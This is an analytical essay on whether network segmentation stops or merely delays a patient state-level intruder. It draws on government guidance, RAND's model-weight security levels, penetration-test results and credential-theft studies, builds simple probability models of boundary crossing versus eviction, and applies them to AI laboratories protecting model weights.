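# Does network segmentation stop a patient intruder or only slow one down?

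## What is segmentation supposed to do against an intruder who is already inside?

Network segmentation divides a computer network into parts, called segments, and controls what passes between them. A boundary is the set of rules, devices and credentials that control what may pass between two segments. A hospital might keep its scanners in one segment and its office computers in another, with a boundary that lets images reach the doctors but blocks almost all traffic to the scanners.

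Segments vary greatly in size. In *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) contrasts the traditional division into a few large blocks with microsegmentation, which goes down to single machines or programs, each with only the connections it needs. An air gap is more drastic because it leaves no network connection at all, so data moves only on physical media or by hand. Segmentation is the network part of compartmentalization, the wider practice of dividing people, information and systems so that no single point of access opens everything.

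Organisations have traditionally put most of their effort into defending the outer edge of the network and trusted whoever got past it. The US National Security Agency's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) illustrates the result with the 2013 breach of the retailer Target. Criminals stole login details from a heating and ventilation contractor, which had access to Target's network to monitor temperatures and energy use. From there they reached the payment terminals and took the details of about 40 million cards. The NSA thinks segmentation and access control would probably have kept the contractor's login away from the payment systems. That seems right, but this is an easy case, because the intruders were criminals rather than a state and, once in the network, met very few obstacles inside it.

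CISA now tells organisations to assume breach, which means designing or testing defences as if an intruder were already inside. This is part of "zero trust", an approach in which organisations don't trust a connection just because it comes from inside the network.

### The same theft in two networks

A hypothetical company keeps a secret design archive. Someone in accounts opens an email attachment, and an attacker gains control of one laptop. That laptop is the foothold, the first machine or account an intruder controls.

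Suppose the network is flat, with no internal boundaries, so the laptop can connect to almost any other machine. The intruder finds a password that an administrator left in a shared folder and uses it to log in to a file server. There it finds traces of other people's logins and uses them to get into more machines. Moving from one machine or account to others in this way is called lateral movement. Before long the intruder controls the central system that decides who may log in where, which is known as domain compromise. It then gives itself access to the archive and copies everything out over the internet. After the first email, none of this takes much skill, because the laptop can reach almost every other machine.

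Now give the company four segments: one for the office, one for research, one from which administrators manage the machines, and an enclave, meaning a small, strictly isolated segment for the most valuable assets. The archive sits in the enclave. The same employee opens the same attachment. From the laptop, the intruder can reach other office machines and a single gateway into research, which demands a researcher's login and a physical security key. A direct connection to the archive fails, and the failure may give the intruder away. (In a scenario in NSA's *Capability 5.1*, a guideline on mapping data flows, a device tries to reach resources outside its scope; the network blocks the connection and raises an alert.)

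So the intruder waits until a researcher logs in to the gateway from an infected office machine, then uses that session to enter the research segment. This is a crossing, which means gaining working access on the far side of a boundary. The intruder must still cross from research to administration and from administration to the enclave, and needs a new weakness each time. The intruder must then get the archive out despite any egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a segment in a given time.

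The company's losses depend on the dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. If the defenders find the intruder after forty days, when it holds only office and research machines, they can attempt eviction, the removal of the intruder from every machine and account it holds. The research notes have already been stolen by then, but the archive is safe. If nobody notices the intruder, it can keep looking for the two crossings it lacks.

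### Two views of what the boundaries buy

The containment view assumes that someone will get in, perhaps unnoticed, and that what they can take depends on what they can reach from their foothold. Boundaries reduce that reach whether or not anyone is watching. The size of the segment therefore limits the loss, however long the intruder stays. An intruder confined to the office segment for three years gets three years of office documents and nothing else.

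Official guidance generally supports using segmentation to contain intruders. NSA writes that organisations with mature internal controls can "isolate network intrusions to a small portion of the network". CISA recommends microsegmentation to shrink the "blast area" of a compromised machine. NIST, the US standards institute, accepts in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021) that an adversary may stay for months or years, or may never be detected, and lists predefined segmentation among the measures that do not depend on detection. If that is right, segmentation can limit the damage even when the defender has not noticed the intruder.

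According to the delay view, segmentation does all of this in the first month of an intrusion but not in the third year. Nearly every boundary permits some connections because the people behind it need them to work, and an intruder can try to exploit each one. The NIST publication *Guide to a Secure Enterprise Network Landscape* (Chandramouli, 2022) lists, among the security problems of modern networks, attacks that use this connectivity to escalate across several network boundaries.

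A patient intruder is a well-resourced attacker, usually a state, that can stay inside a network for months or years and return after being evicted. It can wait for a chance to cross into another segment, even if a crossing is unlikely on any given day. Staff change jobs and keep their old permissions, and administrators open temporary exceptions and forget to close them. The intruder needs one such lapse at each boundary, and it keeps the access it already has while it waits. If those lapses eventually occur, segmentation slows the theft but doesn't limit how much the intruder can steal.

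The two views therefore disagree about whether losses level off while the intruder is still inside or keep growing until someone removes it.

People who think about AI security hold both views. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed about thirty security and AI experts about protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND sorts defences into five security levels by the attackers they should thwart: amateurs at SL1, professionals making opportunistic attempts at SL2, crime syndicates and insiders at SL3, most standard operations by leading state hackers at SL4, and most top-priority operations by the most capable states at SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts largely agreed about the lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought RAND's SL3 measures would secure the weights against every attacker,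 while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND itself offers some support for the view that segmentation only delays an intruder. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd on persistent attackers: "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit, so Dowd's remark, though discouraging, is also a reason to make that surface smaller. RAND also states that most advanced persistent threats, the industry's name for patient intruders, last for years before discovery. That claim deserves some caution, because the work RAND cites for it is a study of how long secret software flaws survive, which is a related but different question.

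The agencies promise less than the containment view needs. After a long unannounced exercise against a federal organisation, CISA recommended segmentation to "impede lateral movement across the network". In an order that CISA quotes, the White House budget office wants to stop an adversary who compromises one component from moving laterally "easily". In an earlier notice (2022), CISA said segmentation "can help prevent or minimize the impact" of an attack. NIST says its guide aims to impede the adversary's movement, increase the work it must do and cut its time on target. *Network Segmentation* (2019, revised May 2026), an entry in the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, likewise says only that isolating parts of a network "may mitigate" an attack in which the intruder sits between two machines and intercepts their traffic.

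Someone who thinks segmentation only delays intruders could agree with nearly all of this guidance. CISA advises defenders to work out how an adversary could bypass a boundary, so that they can monitor the route if they cannot block it. The guidance is meant to instruct network owners, so its wording is weak evidence about how often boundaries hold. Still, it is not an official assurance that segmentation stops state-backed intruders.

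### What would count as a stop

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "stop", which can carry three quite different claims.

The most ambitious goal is to stop the intruder from ever reaching the asset, however long it stays. It is hard to argue that segmentation can do this on any network that people use. Even an air gap does not guarantee it, since RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among 38 ways to get at model weights.

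A timed stop is a more modest claim, that the intruder is unlikely to reach the asset within a stated period. It means little unless it includes a probability, a period and a description of the attacker. RAND's security levels come close, since they describe systems that can "likely thwart" a class of attacker (or, at SL5, systems for which one could plausibly claim this), but they set no period. RAND also scored how feasible each method of attack was for a single operation, and warned that the chance of at least one success rises if many operations are likely.

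The missing time period comes from an argument between two commenters under *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a post from the end of 2024 on the forum LessWrong. One commenter wrote that a company whose AI speeds up AI research tenfold would need "state proof" security, meaning that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. The other, jbash, who mentions a past in "the formal security world", denied that state-proof security exists. jbash took "top priority" to mean one of the three main aims of the entire Chinese state, and replied, "You're not going to get 80 percent two-year protection against that, period."

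The first commenter had meant a smaller threat, one of the three most prioritised cyberattacks of a year. They cited RAND's description of its strongest class of attacker, roughly a thousand experts spending years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. jbash accepted that this was a lesser threat but still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect "a file that's in use" against it for two years. jbash also objected that no company would tolerate the isolation and supply-chain controls that RAND's top level requires.

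Neither commenter offered data. The 80 to 90 percent figure defines success, and nobody in the exchange showed that a real network had met it or could. The definition is still useful because it turns a slogan into a claim that could be true or false. It also shows how far holding out for a set time is from holding out indefinitely. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a network with an 80 percent chance of holding out for two years would have only about a one in three chance of holding out for ten.

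The remaining claim is that segmentation partly stops the intruder, who reaches some compartments but not all of them. This is what happened at the invented company that lost its research notes but kept its archive, and it is also true of the organisation NSA describes, which confines an intrusion to a small portion of its network. An intruder can cross any number of boundaries and still be partly stopped, as long as the crossings don't add up to a path to everything. The value of a partial stop depends entirely on what was in the compartments the intruder reached.

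Arguments about segmentation often confuse these three claims. Showing that every boundary has flaws refutes the claim of an absolute stop, but not the other two. If an intruder spent a year inside the network and never left the office segment, segmentation partially stopped that intruder for that year, but we can't infer what a more capable one would do in five.

### Why AI laboratories care

Segmentation suits an AI laboratory's model weights much better than its other secrets. The weights are a few very large files. RAND puts those of leading models at terabytes, which gives a defender some hope of noticing or preventing an unauthorised copy. Most people who work with the weights do not need to read the whole file, so a company can store it centrally and let staff use it through a narrow interface. This is roughly what an enclave is for. However, jbash's worry about a file in use applies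 here too, because customers expect a commercial model to be online at all hours, and RAND notes that this limits how far a company can isolate it.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge used to build the models, and a short document can hold many of them. RAND left them outside the scope of its report, partly because they are harder to protect. A model's architecture, the structure developers choose before training, is compact enough to leave over a network or "in the mind of an engineer". Many people also need to know it, including researchers who look for improvements and engineers who make the model run efficiently.

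That makes compartmentalization awkward. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Restricting access that tightly is even harder to imagine for techniques that researchers discuss and use every day.

Standing access matters more in these conditions than a single theft. Newer models will overtake a stolen one, but an intruder who stays in the research segment can read each new technique soon after somebody writes it down, and is still there when the laboratory finishes training the next model. A partial stop that protected the enclave perfectly would not prevent the intruder from reading those techniques.

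The AI laboratories also started with little security. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, recalled that the company's security team at one point in 2022 consisted of two part-time people. His complaint was about preparation, though, and better network boundaries can contain an attacker even when a company is otherwise badly prepared.

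## What does a boundary between segments block, and what still gets through?

A boundary enforces a list of permitted connections. Each entry specifies a source, a destination and a service. For example, an entry might allow research machines to log in to the archive's gateway. A strict boundary blocks everything not on the list.

At the hypothetical company with the secret design archive, the list has to include the researchers' gateway, because they need the drawings, and the machines of the administrators who run the archive's servers. The servers also need software updates and backups, the security team wants their logs, and every login has to be checked against the company's login system. The list now has six entries, though most of the staff would probably describe the enclave as sealed off.

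An office laptop can no longer try any of the archive's services directly. But six routes remain, and the intruder needs only one.

To use a route, an intruder needs a permitted connection and a way into the machine at the far end, such as a password, an open session or a software flaw. Network rules can block the connection, but they don't change whether the same password opens machines on both sides of the boundary.

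### The routes that remain

The simplest way for an intruder to cross a boundary is to log in. If a researcher uses one account for both the office and research segments, an intruder who steals the password in the office can use it in research, over a connection that the rules allow. Using a separate account for each segment prevents this, and requiring a physical security key makes a stolen password useless on its own. Neither measure helps much once the researcher has logged in and left a session open, which is how the intruder entered research in the earlier example. Separate accounts also make more work for staff, who have to keep track of them, and for the help desk, which has to create, reset and delete them.

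Separate accounts often depend on one shared login directory, so an intruder who takes over that directory can get past the boundaries between segments. The company can close this route by giving the enclave its own login system that accepts nothing from the office directory. It then has to staff and patch two directories, and delete people from both when they leave. A patient intruder can wait for the company to forget an account in the second directory.

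Some servers have to reach almost every part of the network. Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, assumes that even highly segmented companies keep some connections open for monitoring, backup and administration. Update servers are the most worrying, because other machines install what they send, often with full privileges. A company can give each segment its own management and update servers, though it then has to run several copies of the same system. It can also have machines check a digital signature, which proves who issued an update, before they install it. If staff also test each update before letting it into a segment, known flaws stay unpatched there for longer.

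When an administrator logs in to a Windows computer, it often keeps their credentials in memory, where an intruder who controls that computer can steal them. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (Powell, 2019) describes Microsoft's remedy, which sorts administrators into three tiers and keeps the most powerful ones away from ordinary workstations as far as possible. On the real network Powell studied, almost all the top-tier administrators logged in to machines below their tier. Following the rule properly requires a separate computer for administration, and people wait longer for help when the only administrator who could fix their laptop isn't supposed to log in to it.

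An intruder can cross a boundary through shared storage without a login on the other side. If office and research staff use the same file server, an intruder on the office side can read whatever researchers put there, or leave a harmful file for one of them to open. Separate storage closes this route, and the company can then move files through a transfer point that scans them and requires someone's approval. However, the transfer point slows joint work, and people in a hurry will look for a way around it.

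The boundary device runs software, and a flaw in it may let an intruder take control of the device and rewrite its rules. Microsegmentation moves much of the enforcement onto individual machines, but administrators usually set the rules from one central console, and whoever controls that console can change every boundary at once. Patching quickly and restricting who can reach the device's controls both help. Some organisations put two makes of firewall in a row so that one flaw doesn't open both, but they then need staff who understand both. Where data must flow only one way, organisations can install a data diode, hardware that physically can't carry anything back. This is about the strongest boundary possible, but most software needs a reply and won't work across it.

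Finally, people who work in two segments, such as engineers, carry laptops and memory sticks between them, and intruders have used such devices to cross even air gaps. Locked ports, scanning stations and a second person's approval make this harder, but they also make a two-minute file copy take longer.

### Why so many networks stay open

Nobody closes all of these routes everywhere, and many organisations close few of them. In a survey of 1,000 respondents for Cisco's *Segmentation Report* (2025), 79 percent called segmentation a top priority, but only 33 percent had fully implemented both division into large blocks and microsegmentation. Cisco's *The Segmentation Report 2026* (2026), a follow-up survey about 400 failed projects, lists complex environments, limited visibility and gaps in the available tools as the familiar barriers. Old systems are even harder to segment, which Sakhi's TU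 Delft thesis (2025) attributes to their outdated technology and rigid configurations.

Zero Networks' *One Compromised System and BOOM, Meet Your Blast Radius* (2026) analysed a year of activity in 400 business networks and found that a single compromised system could reach 85 percent of the environment in one step. In the company's *2026 Lateral Movement Exposure Report* (2026), which covers 312 networks, 87 percent of monitored servers accepted remote-administration connections from many internal sources. Zero Networks and Cisco both sell segmentation, so they have a commercial incentive to publish alarming figures. An intruder who can reach a server also can't necessarily log in to it. Still, if the figures are even roughly right, the typical intruder meets hardly any boundaries, and we can learn little from failures in such networks about what good boundaries can do.

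### Putting a number on segmentation

Official frameworks mostly grade segmentation by checklist and self-assessment. Dube proposes a number instead. Segmentedness is the share of all possible pairs of machines that policy forbids to communicate directly. A network of n machines has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so:

segmentedness = 1 − (permitted pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

A completely flat network scores 0, and one in which no machine may contact any other scores 1. Dube calls the share of connections that are permitted "flatness". In a network of n machines, multiplying flatness by n − 1 gives the average number of machines that each machine can reach directly.

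If a company with 5,000 machines blocks connections between 99 percent of pairs, an intruder with a foothold on one machine can still try about 50 others straight away (1 percent of 4,999). If the permitted links were scattered at random and the intruder could use every one, each of those 50 machines would lead to about 50 more. Allowing for overlap, the intruder could reach some 2,000 machines within two steps and practically all 5,000 within three. In a flat network it could reach them all in one step, so blocking 99 percent of connections would add two steps.

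Real links aren't random, and their arrangement can matter more than their number. Suppose the company divides its 5,000 machines into 100 segments of 50 and allows every connection inside a segment but none between segments. Each machine can now reach 49 others, and the score is still 99 percent. But the intruder can never get beyond the 50 machines in the segment where it started, however many steps it takes.

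If one of those machines becomes a management server that is allowed to exchange traffic with all the others, the score falls only from 99.02 to 98.98 percent. But an intruder who can use the server's connections is then at most two steps from any machine in the company.

Dube acknowledges this limitation. The measure deliberately leaves out multi-step movement and the arrangement of links to give a company one simple number to track over time. It also treats a connection restricted to a single service like an unrestricted one. Dube still calls the score "a direct proxy for the difficulty of unauthorized lateral movement", which is odd given these omissions. In the example, the difficulty falls sharply while the score hardly changes. The score is a decent guide to what an intruder can try first, but a company can't use it to determine whether an intruder will be contained.

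Other researchers have built a measure that does follow chains of movement. As Dube describes it, the measure estimates the chance of getting from one machine to another within a chosen number of steps, averaged over all pairs. This comes closer to what a defender wants to know, but it requires assumptions about which links an attacker can abuse, and the computation for each step grows with the cube of the number of machines.

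Dube's measure needs only 97 random test pairs to give an estimate within ten percentage points of the truth at 95 percent confidence, whatever the size of the network. That is precise enough to show whether a flat network is becoming less flat, but not to check a strictly segmented one. In the 5,000-machine company, ten points is the difference between 50 reachable machines and 550. By Dube's formula, establishing that the average machine can reach between 40 and 60 others would take about 9,500 test pairs. The tests Dube suggests try ordinary web and name-lookup services but not remote administration, so they could miss some of the links most useful to an intruder.

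Dube's trial on real data used records of traffic inside companies over several days. In the five densest networks, only 1.7 to 10.2 percent of pairs had communicated. Compared with Zero Networks' 85 percent, this suggests that networks permit far more connections than anyone uses. The comparison is rough because the networks and methods differ, but if it holds, a company could forbid most internal connections without anyone noticing. It would be harder to deal with the few connections that people do use and the rare ones, such as those for disaster recovery, that can sit idle for a year and then be critical.

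### What happened when people tested it

In *Implementing Micro-Segmentation in a Legacy Enterprise Lab Network*, a paper for the security training institute SANS, Ankrah (2026) compared three set-ups of a laboratory Windows network. Like many older company networks, the lab network had a login directory, file services, a web tier and a database tier. The first set-up was flat, the second allowed only the services that machines depended on, and the third also took account of users' roles and restricted the privileged routes for managing machines.

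Ankrah counted permitted flows, reachable machines and the number of steps between them, and timed how long it took to contain an unauthorised attempt after someone observed it. Segmentation materially reduced reach and sped up containment, with a manageable effect on performance. This supports the claim that boundaries reduce what an intruder can try. But the timing started with an observed attempt, so it applies to an intruder who is noticed, and we can infer little from it about one who moves quietly over permitted connections.

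A 2020 test put human attackers into a segmented network. Illumio, which sells microsegmentation software, hired the security firm Bishop Fox to measure how well its product limits lateral movement, and built the test networks itself. Bishop Fox's team started from a machine open to the internet and had to find a database of fake personal records. Illumio did not tell the team what rules were in force, and rebuilt the network after each round. Bishop Fox's *Efficacy of Micro-Segmentation* (2020) gives these times:

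| Rules in force | Machines | Hours to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| None (flat network) | 100 | 0.5 |
| Production separate from development | 100 | 1.5 |
| Each application separate | 100 | 2.25 |
| Each layer of each application separate | 100 | 4.75 |
| Each application separate | 500 | 4.25 |
| Each application separate | 1,000 | 11 |

Tighter rules slowed the team down, by a factor of 9.5 at the strictest setting, but the team still got the records in every round. On 100 machines, the team took less than a working day even under the strictest rules.

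The marketing slightly overstates the result. Under the simplest rules, the attack took an hour and a half instead of half an hour, which is three times as long, or a 200 percent increase. Bishop Fox's *Micro-Segmentation Extends Timeline and Difficulty to Attack* and Illumio's *Efficacy of Microsegmentation* both call it a 300 percent increase in difficulty.

More importantly, every machine in the test accepted the same login credentials, which also gave full control. Bishop Fox explains that this kept the focus on the network rules rather than the team's skill at stealing passwords. That choice is reasonable, and it isolates the effect of the rules unusually well. When the same credentials worked everywhere, the rules delayed the team by a few hours.

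The delay is hard to apply to a real network. The team needed four hours for its first attempt on the flat network and half an hour for the repeat, so familiarity alone made more difference than the simplest rules did. Much of the remaining delay was scanning time. The 11 hours for 1,000 machines is the combined length of all the scans, but the team ran many of them at once and had the records in an hour and 51 minutes.

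No deadline cut the team off, and Bishop Fox describes no defenders trying to catch it, so the test leaves out what may be the main benefit of the rules, which is making an intruder easier to detect. Blocked connection attempts rose from zero on the flat network to 181,772 under the strictest rules, and a defender watching the network could hardly have missed them. A careful intruder would make fewer, though. In the larger networks, the team did less blind scanning because it read the firewall rules on machines it already controlled to see where it could go next. A network ten times the size produced only about three times as many blocked attempts.

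### What happens when credentials are divided

Two studies approach the problem from the other side, and ask how far stolen logins will take an intruder.

*Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (Chen, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses records from an organisation with 5,863 users and 4,474 machines to link each user to the machines their account can open. In each simulation, an intruder starts on five random machines and spreads through every account it can use, with no time limit and no defender.

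Chen and colleagues then split accounts, so that a person who had used one login for several machines now had separate logins for some of them. They call this "segmentation", though it changes accounts, not the network rules. Splitting 15 percent of the links between users and machines cut the intruder's reach to nearly a third of what it had been. Starting with the machines that the most people could access worked best, but it also created the most extra accounts, and they concede that people might be reluctant to use so many.

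They also tested a measure closer to a network rule, tightening access to particular services on particular machines. In traces of real lateral movement among 2,010 machines, tightening fewer than 1.5 percent of the links cut the attack's reach from nearly every machine to roughly a tenth of them. That result is probably too optimistic for a patient intruder, because the test replayed recorded paths and counted a path as contained if it met a tightened link. A live intruder who met one would look for another route.

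Powell modelled credential theft as a contagion on a real Windows network of 3,791 systems. A link from one machine to another means that a login available on the first gives administrator rights on the second. The intruder steals that login, moves to the second machine, and repeats. Powell included no network rules or time limit in the model, and assumed that theft always works and goes unnoticed. In one variant, used to find the machines most worth monitoring, defenders had a 10 percent chance of detecting each new access.

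Using only the administrator accounts stored on individual machines, an intruder could reach about three others from the average machine. The arrangement of the links again mattered more than their number. If the same 8,747 links had been placed at random, the average would have been well over 2,000, but more than 40 percent of them pointed to the same two machines.

Powell then added a week of records showing where administrators had logged in. The average machine now led to 373 others, about a tenth of the network. Login sessions on only 362 machines caused the increase. This suggests that a company can divide its ordinary accounts well and still lose most of the benefit because of where a few dozen administrators log in.

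The countermeasures helped unevenly. Remote Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps administrators' login material off the machines they connect to, reduced average reach in the model from 373 machines to 270. Blocking remote logins by accounts local to a machine cut one especially well-connected machine's reach from 80 others to 3, but another's only from 80 to 67.

Averages also understate the risk here, because a patient intruder can try more than once. On Powell's network, about 4 percent of workstations were one step away from a top-level administrator's session, and Remote Credential Guard did not change that figure. An intruder who got onto 17 workstations picked at random would have had roughly even odds of landing on at least one of that 4 percent. Powell stresses that these numbers describe only one network. A company's exposure to this kind of theft depends on who logs in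 where, which a diagram of its boundaries doesn't show.

### How much the rules do on their own

Network rules stop an intruder when no chain of permitted connections leads to the asset. A stolen password is useless against a machine that the intruder can't contact, directly or through other machines. But few useful machines are that isolated, and the archive, with its six permitted connections, isn't. Where a chain exists, the outcome depends on how many of its connections the intruder can use.

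A rough calculation shows how rules and credentials together limit an intruder. In the 5,000-machine company, each machine has about 50 permitted links. Suppose again that the links are random, and that the intruder can use one in ten because it has a working login or knows of a flaw. That leaves five usable links per machine, enough to reach more than 99 percent of the network. The spread dies out only when the average machine has less than one usable link, which here means that the intruder can use fewer than one in 50 permitted links. If it can use one in 100, it reaches on average about one machine beyond its foothold.

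To get below that threshold, the company can permit fewer connections or make fewer of them usable, and it will probably have to do both. Once only the connections people need are left, any further cuts will block some of those. In the Bishop Fox test, the shared credentials worked on every machine, so even very strict rules only delayed the intruder. Powell's network shows the opposite weakness. Its ordinary administrator accounts gave little reach, but the model leaves out software flaws, and on a flat network an intruder with a suitable flaw could attack any machine without a login.

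So rules alone mostly delay the intruder and give defenders a chance to notice them, and much of the case for containment depends on dividing credentials as well. None of these studies tested strict rules and divided credentials together against a skilled attacker with months to work. Ankrah's role-aware set-up comes closest in design, but it was a laboratory network. The share of usable links also changes over time, so a network that would contain an intruder today may not contain one who is still there in two years.

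## When does delay add up to a stop?

Makers rate safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools, because no safe resists forever. A twenty-minute safe is good enough if the police arrive in ten. Similarly, a network boundary can be good enough without holding for years if someone evicts the intruder within weeks.

### Protection has to outlast detection and response

The security consultant Winn Schwartau turned this idea into a rule for computer networks, called time-based security. Schwartau, in *Analogue Network Security*, a set of slides from 2015, dates the original model to 1994, and in 1998 Schwartau presented it at the hacker conference DEF CON. A Times Higher Education article that Schwartau wrote in 2000 describes how he and a colleague worked it out on bar napkins in Warsaw while their hosts were five hours late. They concluded that a network is secure only if its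 protection lasts longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it:

P > D + R

Schwartau illustrates the formula with a jewellery shop. The alarm takes a second to sound, and the robbers expect the police two minutes later. If the window gives no protection, they have 121 seconds. If the alarm sounds at the first blow and the glass takes three minutes to break, they get nothing.

Schwartau didn't trust P, though. The article calls protection "unmeasurable" and advises network owners to speed up detection and reaction, which they can time. That advice is sensible, but an owner who doesn't know P can't tell whether it is larger than D + R, however small D + R becomes. To apply the rule to segmentation, somebody has to estimate P, the time an intruder needs to cross the boundaries.

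Engineers who protect nuclear sites estimate delay by testing how long people take to get through fences and doors. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, gives their rule that guards must be able to respond in less time than the adversary still needs after the first detection. The last place on the adversary's path where this holds is the critical detection point, and an alarm beyond it comes too late.

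According to guidance from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, "all barriers can eventually be defeated" and only delay after the first detection helps the response. If a thief spends all night cutting through a wall unnoticed, the wall gives the guards no extra time to respond. *PPS Design* (2025), a training module from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, still lists "delay after detection" as a design principle.

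The IAEA also gives a formula for the chance of interrupting an adversary in time. If K detection opportunities come early enough, and P₁ to P_K are their chances of success, then:

chance of interruption = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − P_K)

Suppose an intruder needs 30 days to cross each of four boundaries, and each crossing has a 50 percent chance of raising an alarm that someone acts on. Eviction takes 40 days from the alarm. An alarm at the first crossing leaves 90 days before the intruder crosses the last boundary, and one at the second leaves 60, so either gives enough time. An alarm at the third leaves only 30 days, which is too few. The chance of evicting the intruder in time is therefore 75 percent. A company that counted all four alarms would overestimate it at 94 percent.

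Nuclear engineers repeat this calculation for every path to the target and judge the site by the worst one. In the IAEA's example, an intruder can get past the outer layer through a gate or a fence, and past the inner layer through either of two doors or two walls, which makes eight paths. The same applies to a network. If an intruder can go through the backup server, the time needed to break the researchers' gateway doesn't matter.

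### A race at every boundary

On a nuclear site, delay before detection is worthless because the sensors sit at fixed points, and a thief who spends longer at an unwatched wall doesn't pass any more of them. In a network, defenders can also search for intruders, review old logs or notice something odd during routine maintenance. Each extra day an intruder spends inside gives them another chance to find the intrusion, so delay before detection helps as long as somebody is looking.

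The simplest way to capture this is to treat each boundary as a race. The intruder crosses boundaries at an average rate λ, and the defenders find and evict it at an average rate μ. Both rates stay constant, so the chance of either event on a given day doesn't depend on what has happened before. The chance that the crossing comes first is λ/(λ + μ). After each crossing the race starts again, so the chance of crossing n boundaries in a row is:

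(λ/(λ + μ))ⁿ

In a hypothetical network, an intruder takes 30 days on average to cross each boundary. If eviction comes after 90 days on average, crossings occur at three times the rate of evictions, so the intruder has a 3/4 chance of crossing each boundary before being evicted. If eviction comes after 10 days on average, the chance is 1/4.

| Boundaries | Chance of crossing all, eviction after 90 days on average | Chance of crossing all, eviction after 10 days on average | Average time to cross all, no detection |
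|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 30 days |
| 2 | 56% | 6% | 60 days |
| 4 | 32% | 0.4% | 120 days |
| 8 | 10% | 0.002% | 240 days |

Without detection, μ is zero and the formula gives 1 for any number of boundaries, so the intruder always gets through. Crossing n boundaries takes n/λ days on average, and going from four boundaries to eight adds 120 days. With detection, each boundary multiplies the intruder's chance of success by a number smaller than one, so going from four to eight cuts that chance from 0.4 percent to 0.002 percent.

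So each view of segmentation is right for some networks. If nobody is looking for the intruder, boundaries only delay it, but if defenders usually evict it before it crosses the next boundary, a few boundaries make the intruder unlikely to succeed.

Only the ratio of the crossing rate to the eviction rate matters, so making each crossing take twice as long helps exactly as much as evicting intruders in half the time. Attackers who cross boundaries faster, as AI agents may, cancel out an equal improvement in detection.

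### What "bounded loss" means

The four boundaries above form a chain, with the asset at the end. A company's project files may instead be in compartments side by side, each containing something the intruder wants. If the intruder works on one compartment at a time, the expected number of further compartments it reads before eviction is λ/μ. This is 3 if eviction takes 90 days and one third if it takes 10.

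Segmentation bounds a loss in the sense that the expected loss depends on the ratio of the two rates and hardly at all on the number of compartments. Companies with 50 and 500 compartments would both expect to lose about three.

The bound applies only to the average. With eviction after 90 days, the intruder still has about a 6 percent chance of reading at least ten more compartments. The bound also fails if the intruder can work on many compartments at once. If each of 20 compartments is a separate race between the intruder and eviction, the intruder reads an average of 15 with the slower eviction and 5 with the faster one. The calculation also counts each compartment only once, although an intruder who stays in a research segment can read whatever people write there later.

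### When the intruder comes back

A patient intruder doesn't stop after one eviction. If it makes twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one crosses all four boundaries rises from 0.4 percent to about 7.5 percent. If defenders take 90 days to evict it each time, it is practically certain to succeed within twenty attempts.

An intruder evicted after 10 days each time can make twenty attempts in about 200 days if it gets a new foothold on the day of each eviction and starts again from the first boundary. If it keeps doing this, it will eventually succeed. The average wait is about 194 days with eviction after 90 days and about seven years with eviction after 10. A seven-year average delay is still very useful for protecting a secret that will be out of date in two years.

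Under the same assumptions, the 10-day network has roughly a 75 percent chance of holding out for two years. That is just short of the 80 to 90 percent that one of the LessWrong commenters wanted from "state proof" security, even though the company finds and removes intruders in ten days on average.

Making re-entry difficult helps a great deal. If the intruder needs 90 days to find a new way in after each eviction, the average wait in the 10-day case rises from seven years to about seventy. Defenders get this benefit only if they find and close the route the intruder used, instead of just cleaning the infected machines.

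Treating attempts as independent can understate or overstate an intruder's chances, because both sides learn from earlier attempts. A returning intruder may still have working passwords and remembers the layout of the network, which helped Bishop Fox's team a great deal on its second attempt. But the defenders may have closed the crossing that worked last time.

### Weaknesses that the boundaries share

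The multiplication is only valid if each boundary is a separate obstacle. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a single credential opens every boundary after the first. In that case the intruder has to win only one race. The overall chance of success in the 10-day example rises from 0.4 percent to about 2.9 percent:

0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.004 ≈ 0.029

Almost nine tenths of this risk comes from the shared credential. Adding boundaries barely reduces the risk, which would still be 2.5 percent with a hundred of them, so the company would do better to look for the credential. In the Bishop Fox test, which had a shared login, the chance put at 10 percent here was 100 percent.

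Real networks have concentrations of this kind. On the network Powell studied, many administrator accounts could open the same two machines. An intruder starting from any of 1,853 systems would meet the same defences at those machines, so one flaw in those defences would work on every route.

Shared weaknesses also make it harder to calculate the effect of repeated attempts. If the credential either exists for the whole period or doesn't, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is about 17 percent. If each attempt has a separate 10 percent chance of finding such a credential, perhaps because administrators keep making the same mistake, the chance is about 44 percent, even though the average risk per attempt is the same.

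### When eviction fails, or never comes

The calculations so far assume that defenders who find the intruder remove it completely. Powell also treats an attack as over once anyone detects the intruder on any system. But if defenders clean nine machines and miss a tenth, the intruder keeps its place in the network. If half of all evictions fail, complete evictions come half as often, and the intruder's chance of success in the 10-day example rises from 0.4 to 2.6 percent. If nine in ten fail, it rises to 35 percent, which is higher than with complete eviction after 90 days. The nuclear engineers account for this problem by multiplying the chance that guards interrupt an adversary by the chance that they then defeat it.

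Assuming a constant detection rate also hides the danger of intruders who are never detected, because it implies that anyone who stays long enough will eventually be caught. Suppose instead that 5 percent of intruders use methods the defenders can't detect, and the others are evicted after 10 days on average, as before. The overall chance of crossing four boundaries is then about 5.4 percent, and nearly all the intruders who succeed are undetectable ones.

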